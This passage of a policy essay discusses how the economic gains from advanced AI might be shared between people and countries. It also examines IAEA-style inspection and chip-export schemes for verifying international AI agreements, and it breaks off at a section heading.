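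Trammell and Patel can answer that if robots can quickly build more robots, investors could earn many times today's 5 percent, even after obsolescence. Nobody knows whether the higher returns would outweigh the losses from obsolescence. But even in Albrecht's middle case, where capital takes 70 percent of income, workers' share would fall from more than half to less than a third.

Another objection is that people will still pay for human company and performance. Trammell addresses this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In one of his examples, machine-made goods can give people up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. Labour's share still eventually rises towards 100 percent, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that people would pay more for a few concert tickets than for another warehouse full of cars.

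Trammell doubts this outcome. Natural resources would also remain scarce and could take a growing share of spending, and governments might always want more weapons. People also have limited time, so a human concert would have to compete with entertainment that was better in every respect except being human. The market is also small today. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in that sector less than 0.6 percent. Trammell adds that wages could rise even if labour's share approached zero, though he thinks they might disappear too.

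How much a large capital share matters depends on who owns the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income in the United States, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. Many AI companies have also stayed private, which excludes most small investors. Private firms' part of US corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent since 2000. Mowshowitz points out in his reply, *Dos Capital*, that the whole scenario assumes people still control the machines. If they lost control, share ownership would matter little.

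### Poor countries' main route to growth

Countries differ even more than individuals in what they own. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could bring in foreign equipment and know-how and employ underused workers more productively. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would slow or end this catch-up growth. An investor who doesn't need workers has little reason to build in a country whose main attraction is cheap labour.

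Natural resources would help only some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because it has plenty of oil, but payments for natural resources amount to only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022) warned in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence* that AI creates winner-takes-all dynamics that favour highly skilled people and the countries at the technological frontier.

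A country can lose income because of AI even if its citizens can use AI cheaply. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year from call centres that serve foreign companies, and AI can do the same work for $1 billion. The foreign companies save $9 billion a year, and the country loses $10 billion in income. Its own businesses may also gain from AI, but those gains would have to be very large to offset the loss.

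In 2025 three international organisations published forecasts that assume less drastic change. The IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI* modelled the world economy using how exposed each country's industries are to AI, how well prepared the country is, and how easily it can get the technology and data. It found that the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

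The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* gave more hopeful projections. In its simulations, if poorer countries remain behind in technology, AI raises incomes by 14 percent in high-income economies by 2040 but only 8 percent in low-income ones. If poorer countries halve the gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely, low-income economies gain 15 percent. Even then, the income gap in dollars would grow, because a gain of 14 percent on an income of $50,000 is $7,000, while a gain of 15 percent on an income of $1,000 is $150.

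The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*, which focuses on Asia and the Pacific, estimated that AI could add about 2 percentage points to the region's annual growth. It also warned that AI could reverse a long decline in inequality between countries. None of these three reports models an economy in which machines can do all human work, so we can't use them to judge whether Trammell and Patel are right about that case. But they suggest that poor countries could fall behind well before machines can do that.

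People in richer countries also use AI more. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 24.7 percent of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI, compared with 14.1 percent in the "Global South". The gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months. But the countries that build AI aren't always the ones that use it most. The share of working-age people using it was 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore, but only 28 percent in the United States. A small country with good infrastructure and a skilled population can therefore use AI widely without having a frontier AI company of its own.

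### Which gains spread by themselves

Even without an agreement, access to last year's AI spreads to anyone with a device, a connection and the skills to use it, because developers compete on price and open-weight models remain available even if a developer raises its prices. Where companies that use AI have to compete for customers, they pass on their savings too. These gains include much of what people want from AI, such as cheap medical information or tutoring.

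Older models are worth much less when the aim is to beat somebody who has a newer one. A bank defending itself against hackers or a company trying to discover a drug before its rivals may need the best model available. The model's owner decides who gets it, and the owner or its government may have good reasons to refuse access.

Income from AI goes to the owners of the capital that produces it. Wages have spread the gains from earlier technologies because employers needed workers. If employers need fewer workers, people without capital will depend on taxes, public funds or other deliberate transfers for their share.

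The gains that spread depend on competition, which also gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety. Mergers between AI companies could make an accident less likely, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, but they would also weaken the competition that has made AI cheap. A government that slowed the race by leaving a single developer in charge would have to regulate that developer's prices or find another way to share its earnings.

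## Ways to share the gains from AI

The most familiar way to share a company's earnings is to tax them. The government spends the money on its own citizens, who don't have to rely on the company's goodwill. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours this if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. Another option is universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments of their own.

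But a tax mainly helps the people of the country that collects it. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American AI model has no claim on the American budget, except through foreign aid. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. Even at that rate, the sums would be modest. If AI raised US output by a tenth, or $3.3 trillion a year, 0.7 percent of the gain would be about $23 billion.

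### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to share part of any extraordinarily large profits with the whole world. They would sign before anyone knows which of them will succeed. Their shareholders would bear the cost. A separate body would spend the money for the common good, though the paper leaves open who would run that body and how it would choose between, say, equal payments to everyone and faster help for the poorest.

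The payment depends on the company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the world economy's total output. The paper's illustrative rates work like income tax bands. The paper gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
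| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion, just under 10 percent of its profit. That is about $700 for each of the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty today.

The thresholds are so high that the clause would raise very little in most futures. World output is now roughly $127 trillion, so a company earning $1 trillion a year would owe about $9 billion, less than 1 percent of its profit. The clause also raises much less if several companies share the gains. A single company with profits of 5 percent of world output would owe about 0.8 percent of world output. Ten companies with profits of 0.5 percent each would together owe 0.04 percent, a twentieth as much, on the same total profit. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*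 mainly criticizes the clause for taking effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree.

Companies might sign because the promise costs little while success is still unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the expected cost was about $650 million, roughly 1.6 times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might recruit staff more easily, and governments might be less inclined to seize its profits.

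The expected cost of signing is much higher once success is in sight. It is about $580 billion if the same payments have a 20 percent chance of starting in five years. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved, and the cheapest time to sign has probably passed. The legal case for signing also weakens. US directors may make reasonable donations that serve the company, and they argue that courts should judge the clause by its expected cost at signing, which makes a $650 million promise much easier to defend than a $580 billion one.

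A company that had signed could try to escape in several ways, and O'Keefe and colleagues have an answer to most of them:

- It could move profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should cover the whole group.
- It could pay its shareholders first, but US law allows dividends only from what is left after a company's liabilities, and the clause would create a liability.
- It could sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit.

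It is harder to deal with a company that keeps its profits low by spending its revenue on chips. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing what the company owes on its market value instead of its profits, since shareholders would object if managers lowered it. The company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

### Company stakes and founders' pledges

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it dropped the limit and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a block of shares.

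The public lost a claim that could have been enormous if OpenAI had built superintelligence, but the OpenAI Foundation gained assets it can use much sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025 percent of those holdings. Its giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which calls the Foundation the largest US charity by assets, reports that it approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out hundreds of millions. The Foundation first aims to commit $25 billion, partly to health research, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*.

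Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. To spend it, the Foundation must sell shares or wait for dividends, and it would lose much of its wealth if OpenAI's value fell. Other nonprofits also doubt its independence. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that watches OpenAI, asks whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Nobody outside the Foundation has a right to the money, so the Foundation decides who benefits. Its $167 billion stake is worth only about $20 for each person in the world. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the stake could fund a one-time payment of about $200 to everyone.

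Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven founders had each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and that they could do so without losing voting control. These are personal pledges, so other shareholders would keep all their gains. The strength of such a pledge depends on whether it is binding. O'Keefe and colleagues describe two existing models: the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth, and the Founders Pledge, which binds entrepreneurs to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares.

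### Public wealth funds and Open Global Investment

Governments can own shares on behalf of their citizens. Norway saves its oil revenue in a fund to benefit present and future generations, and the fund was worth more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote about it. Norway was able to charge companies for extracting its oil, but a country without AI companies has nothing similar to charge for, so it would have to buy shares in foreign ones at the market price.

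Such a fund works as insurance. The country in the earlier example loses $10 billion a year when AI replaces its call centres. If it had put $10 billion into AI shares, and the success that closed the call centres had also made the shares five times as valuable, the fund would be worth $50 billion. At a 4 percent return, it would provide $2 billion a year, a fifth of the lost income. To replace all of it, the country would have had to invest $50 billion beforehand, which few poor countries can afford. Dennis and colleagues describe an international version, in which a group of governments would buy AI shares and distribute the dividends across borders. That would help poor countries more, provided that rich ones put up the money.

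In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a model for developing AGI based on wide share ownership. One or more companies would build AGI under rules set by their host government, probably the United States. Anyone in the world could buy shares, including rival governments, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. Ordinary shares would carry one vote each, and only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with ten or more votes. Bostrom says the model is close to the status quo. He offers it for comparison with other plans and is not strongly convinced that it is the best one.

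Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a US government project. The Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is about 0.90 to 0.92. Ownership of a project that belonged equally to all Americans would be more unequal, at 0.96, because 95.8 percent of the world's people would own none of it. This is a good argument against nationalising AI for the sake of equality. But share ownership offers much less to people with no savings to invest, who would depend on taxes, or on charities and governments buying shares for them.

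The model may do more to calm rivals than to help the poor. If Chinese investors owned a large part of the leading American company, China would lose less by coming second. Bostrom admits that this wouldn't persuade rivals to give up their own projects, since Washington could still refuse to sell them the most powerful AI. Foreign ownership might still make those projects less urgent.

The greatest danger is that the host government nationalises the company once its profits and military value become clear. Bostrom suggests passing laws and signing treaties against this, and placing data centres in several countries, which could seize them if Washington broke its word. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, an explanatory article about the model, reports the objection that even the United States may be unable to make such a commitment credible. Bostrom replies that this affects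 whether countries will adopt the model, not whether it is desirable, and that investors still trust Washington enough to buy its bonds. But it is much easier to trust Washington to repay ordinary debts than to let Chinese shareholders keep a fifth of a company that could decide a war. US officials can already stop foreigners from buying even a minority stake in a sensitive company.

Another objection, from the researcher Wei Dai, is that the model rewards company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks praise and blame are better remedies than financial punishment after the fact, and would accept higher taxes, though not close to 100 percent. A related problem is that wide ownership would give many more people a financial reason to oppose slowing down AI development.

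### What states could give one another

Some people want governments to share AI with other countries because they think it unfair that workers should lose their livelihoods while the gains go to foreign shareholders. Others want poor countries to grow faster, or to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. Governments of countries with frontier AI companies also have strategic reasons to share, since they could offer benefits to countries that adopt safety rules, help enforce export controls or buy their technology.

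Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that states could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished models, and money. Resources include compute and skills, which raise different problems.

| What is shared | Who might pay | Who gains first | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Governments, donors, cloud companies | Local developers | High cost; lack of skills or electricity; training of dangerous models |
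| Skills | Governments, companies, international bodies | Students and researchers | Trained people emigrate |
| Access to models | Developers through lower prices, governments through subsidies | People who already have devices and connections | Misuse; withdrawal by the supplier |
| Money | Shareholders or taxpayers | Whoever the fund or government chooses | Opposition from voters; corruption |

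One resource may be of little use without the others. A data centre needs engineers, who may leave if they have no data centre to use. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there. China's offer of training places could have the same problem if people have no good jobs to return to.

AI access can be expensive in poor countries even when the price looks low. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least 20 percent of average income in the poorest countries. Developers could charge less there, as Netflix does, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price, and many developers were already losing money. Money is the most flexible thing to share, because a country that needs clinics more than AI access can spend it on clinics.

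Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and with AI tools for narrow purposes such as farming or health care. These would be useful even if AI progress slowed, and they carry few risks. Governments could also borrow ideas from older schemes for sharing vaccines or the royalties from seabed mining.

Funding to share the gains from AI has so far been tiny. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed about $100 million to AI development in Africa. In 2024, a US-led partnership pledged $100 million to expand AI skills and access in developing countries. Anthropic now spends $100 million on computing in about a day. In July 2026, Guterres promised recommendations for the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI, but no money.

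### Dangerous capability and dependence

The main difficulty is that AI is dual-use, so sharing useful capabilities can spread dangerous ones too. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and a recipient could use shared compute to train a harmful model. A country that receives advanced AI may also join the race because it now sees a chance of winning. Dennis and colleagues cite a model of competition in which sharing technology with a competitor that is behind has this effect.

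Sharing income does much less to spread dangerous capabilities, although a government could spend the money on chips. Supervised access is also fairly safe. The model stays on its developer's computers and people use it over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and cut off users. A cloud company can similarly supervise compute by checking whether customers are training high-risk models.

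But the power to cut off terrorists also lets a supplier cut off a country. If a government runs its hospitals and tax office on a foreign model, the supplier's government can threaten to withdraw the model during an unrelated dispute. Many people in poorer countries therefore regard access without control as dependence. Dennis and colleagues describe an even more cynical possibility, in which a powerful state restricts trade in AI and then offers to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise stresses that AI develops within existing imbalances of power.

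Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies shows how hard it can be to tell an incentive from pressure. Members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules, and spread AI's economic benefits faster. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and staying outside would become steadily less attractive. Amodei stresses that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The offer would look generous to a country that accepts the standards, but a country that objects to them would have to choose between its policy and its access to advanced AI.

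No arrangement can fully satisfy both sides, because if a supplier can withdraw a model, the country using it can't be certain of keeping it. The conflict is much less serious for older models. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so giving a country last year's AI to run on its own computers would add little to the capabilities already available. Last year's AI would also be good enough for many schools and clinics. Suppliers could then limit supervised access to the newest models, where the risk of misuse is greatest.

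Recipients would also be less dependent if they had more skilled people and computing power of their own, and a say in the rules. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN study of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, which found that only the G7 countries took part in all seven and 118 countries took part in none. Joining such initiatives would help countries object to unfair conditions, but wouldn't stop a supplier from cutting them off. Bostrom's voting shares would give them a little more influence, although the other shareholders could outvote any country that held 20 percent.

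### Making the promise hold

Companies can most easily promise a share of their profits before they have any, and the promise becomes easiest to break once the profits arrive. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns even earlier. The cap was 100 times the investment for its first investors, and OpenAI removed it to attract more investment, long before superintelligence had produced returns that large.

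O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to start paying early for this reason. The 1 percent band would raise little, but it would get companies used to paying and the distributor used to spending the money. If a company later denied that it had meant to be bound, a court could cite its earlier payments as evidence that it had. The contract would still depend on the government whose courts enforce it. That government could change the law to keep the money at home, and the intended recipients abroad would have no vote on the change.

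Promises between states are weaker still, because no court can force a powerful country to pay. One answer is to hand over assets in advance, because taking back shares that a fund already owns is harder than cancelling a promise of future dividends. A data centre on the recipient's territory also gives it a physical asset, though one that loses value quickly if the supplier stops replacing the chips.

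Another option is to share the gains in instalments, with a country receiving money or access to AI each year in return for keeping to safety rules that year. This also protects the supplier, since a country that received everything at once could then ignore the rules. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the arrangement works only while each side has something to lose in the next round. Other states therefore have good reason to secure their assets before anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage.

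## Inspection in exchange for access: the IAEA

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up in stages if every other country accepted international control of the technology. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, told a new UN commission that it had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The commission never agreed on a plan. In 1957 governments set up the IAEA around a smaller bargain, in which countries get help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and let inspectors check that they aren't making weapons. Several proposals for AI copy this bargain, with advanced chips in place of uranium.

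### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Baruch's plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department in early 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough. They wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every activity with military uses, leaving power stations and peaceful research to states. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would fall far behind if the agreement collapsed. Bostrom's idea of placing AI data centres in several countries has a similar purpose. The consultants also wanted the authority to do its own advanced research so that it would know enough to recognise a threat (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026).

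Baruch made the plan tougher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected to this order. He said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue negotiating.

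Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months, and the veto would stay. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Stalin had already committed the Soviet Union to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the two countries' combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

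This is only one case, and historians know much more about the American decisions than the Soviet ones. But any agreement on AI would also face the problem of who goes first. If talks began with a full survey of Chinese data centres while American companies kept their unreleased models to themselves, China would have the same objection as the Soviet Union. Taking smaller steps at the same time would leave each side with less to lose if the other walked away.

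### Peaceful technology in return for inspection

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share some of its nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. The proposal led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. By then, according to Summerscales, uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had thought, so an international authority could no longer hope to control every mine. Under its statute, the IAEA should "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and ensure as far as it can that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

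The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the bargain. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their nuclear material. It also forbids other members to supply them with nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, unless safeguards apply. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate disarmament.

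The IAEA's own aid is a small part of what countries gain by accepting inspections. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) lists an expected €129.1 million for technical cooperation in 2026, or about €0.7 million for each of the agency's 180 members. For a country that wants nuclear power, being allowed to buy reactors and fuel from other members is worth far more.

The bargain also spread some of the knowledge it was supposed to control. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan as countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. An agency that offered AI as a reward would run the same risk, because AI also has both civilian and military uses.

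### How safeguards work

The IAEA's safeguards follow five steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of the facilities that handle it.
2. Operators keep accounts of the material that enters, leaves and stays at each facility.
3. Inspectors check the accounts by counting, weighing and sampling, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits.
4. The IAEA's director general reports any serious problem to the agency's board, which consists of 35 member countries.
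5. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it refers the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg. It should then have 520 kg. If inspectors find 518 kg, somebody may have taken the other 2 kg, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

The IAEA judges missing material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of only 0.1 percent equals a significant quantity, so inspectors can't rely on accounts alone. The IAEA (2025) also aims to detect the loss of a significant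 quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, and reached conclusions about 175 of those states (IAEA, 2025). For some states, an outdated form of agreement limits the checks so much that the IAEA no longer draws a conclusion.

The IAEA's verification work is cheap by the standards of AI. The 2026 budget for it is €171.4 million, 39 percent of the agency's regular operating budget and about what Anthropic spends on computing in two days. Members refused to raise the regular budget in line with prices, even though the agency has more material and facilities to check than ever. The European Union complained in a statement to the board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, that more than half the members had not paid their contributions. An AI agency could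 instead charge the companies it inspected, though it would then depend on them for its income.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq accepted inspections of the material it declared while secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. The programme was not in the declared accounts, so inspectors discovered its scale only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an optional additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access to places a government has not declared.

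In North Korea, the inspectors did notice in 1992 that their samples did not match what the government had told them about its plutonium. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. After a deal that froze the programme for some years, North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA could detect a violation but could not stop it. The Security Council has that power, but each of its five permanent members can still use the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

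The trouble in Iran also began with samples, which inspectors took in 2019 and 2020 at three places that Iran had not declared. The samples contained man-made uranium particles, and the IAEA spent years asking Iran to explain them. Its board requested a full assessment, which the agency delivered in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing nuclear sites.

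By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but they still could not check Iran's stocks of enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the conflict had a "detrimental effect" on the safeguards system (IAEA, 2026). In October he told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

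A month later, the two sides were no closer. The IAEA asked Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). By then, inspectors had been away from the bombed sites for 17 months, compared with the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium.

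Other states will have noticed that accepting inspectors did not protect Iran from attack, although Western governments can point out that Iran hid nuclear work long before anyone bombed it. Some proposals for deterring superintelligence suggest bombing a rival's data centres, and a government that thinks it might be attacked this way could be reluctant to provide a list of its sites.

### What states would declare about AI

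The nuclear model still has prominent supporters. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, cite nuclear weapons as a global risk that the world has managed to govern. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how inspection could work for AI. It covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, because looking for smaller projects would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even people's home computers.

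Owners of large data centres would declare their chips, and the companies that used them would declare what they had trained or run. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- Companies really did the work they declared.
- The models, data and code in that work followed the rules.
- Nobody used the declared chips for other large projects.
- Nobody had a large set of chips that the state had not declared.

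A cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching each of three kinds of violation but only a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat would build the data centre and face a 40 percent risk of being caught. Iraq's nuclear programme escaped notice in much the same way.

The declarations would contain much more valuable secrets than a list of nuclear material. Checking a model requires its weights, code and some of its data, which are most of what a thief would want. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that companies submit these to secure computers that run agreed tests and release only a little information, such as whether the model passed. Releasing so little would also reduce the risk that inspections reveal how close a race is and lead both sides to cut more corners.

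One possible rule would require developers, before releasing a model widely, to test whether it could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Writing the right rule may be harder than checking compliance, because an inspector could confirm that a company had stayed under a limit on computing power, or that a model had scored below some mark on a test, without knowing whether the model was safe.

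Inspection could protect countries that receive AI as well as those that fear it. A government that accepted limits in return for a rival's best model would struggle to tell whether it was getting that model or a weaker one. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors could check which model produced the answers and whether the developer had a better one.

### How inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle check all four points.

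| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and keep traces of their work | A skilled state might defeat them; owners might have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare a site's total computing with the work it declared | Small violations can hide in the measurement error |
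| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries may not trust the evidence |

Using several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5 percent chance. But some methods can fail for the same reason. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

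The methods that rely on people could start soonest, so an agreement signed in 2026 would depend heavily on employees and spies. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified with the technical methods, but they expect states to be able to get around those methods until researchers have made substantial progress. The UK AI Security Institute ran an early pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that used secure hardware for confidential safety tests, though Baker and colleagues think skilled attackers could probably break into current versions of such hardware.

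The sensors have the same weakness as plutonium accounts. If a company had a million chips and inspectors could measure their use to within 1 percent, work on 10,000 chips could go undetected. That is well above the "thousands" that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale.

The inspectors could come from an international agency or from the rival government. Both arrangements have worked for nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly under their arms treaties. Direct inspection may suit the United States and China because they would not need to trust a third party with their secrets. But other countries would then have to trust the two governments' findings, so an agreement that promised benefits to all countries would need inspectors they all trusted.

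### Chips as the reward

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that would fit together:

- National regulators would require risk assessments before the largest training runs, audits of data centres, and tests before release.
- An International AI Agency would bring national rules into line, monitor whether countries followed them, and promote research and access.
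- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
- The United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier AI in a joint project.

The Secure Chips Agreement would give the AI agency leverage over countries, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for the IAEA. A country that refused inspection would lose the right to buy chips it badly wanted, and could regain that right by complying. This leverage would last because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them would soon fall behind.

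The supply of advanced AI chips is also easier to control than that of nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Fewer than one in 400,000 computer chips are of the most advanced AI type, so the controls would not affect ordinary electronics. Belfield thinks a useful registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

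Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips in a country and smugglers have removed 5,000. A random check of 100 would have a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If smugglers had removed only 1,000, the chance would be 63 percent, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light.

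Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly, as the IAEA did. The first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the IAEA took about thirteen years to agree on its model for fuller inspections. Slow growth is a serious weakness in a plan for AI, because an agency that took even three years to start work would inspect a very different technology from the one its founders had in mind.

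Another problem is China, which Belfield thinks would probably not join at the start because of its general hostility with the United States, its objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency of American allies could still set standards for countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips. But it could not ease the fears between the United States and China that drive the race.

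Belfield replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the 2024 controls did not. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspecting how buyers use their chips could replace bans on whole countries, so that American companies earned more. But Washington now lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and each sale reduces the reward it could offer China for accepting inspectors. That reward may also be worth less than Belfield assumed, since Chinese models are only months behind despite the controls.

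Poorer countries could object that the scheme divides the world, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that need permission. Belfield accepts this drawback. Under the treaty, the two groups have obligations to each other, at least on paper, but in the joint project Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and other members to be informed or consulted.

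### How far the nuclear comparison holds

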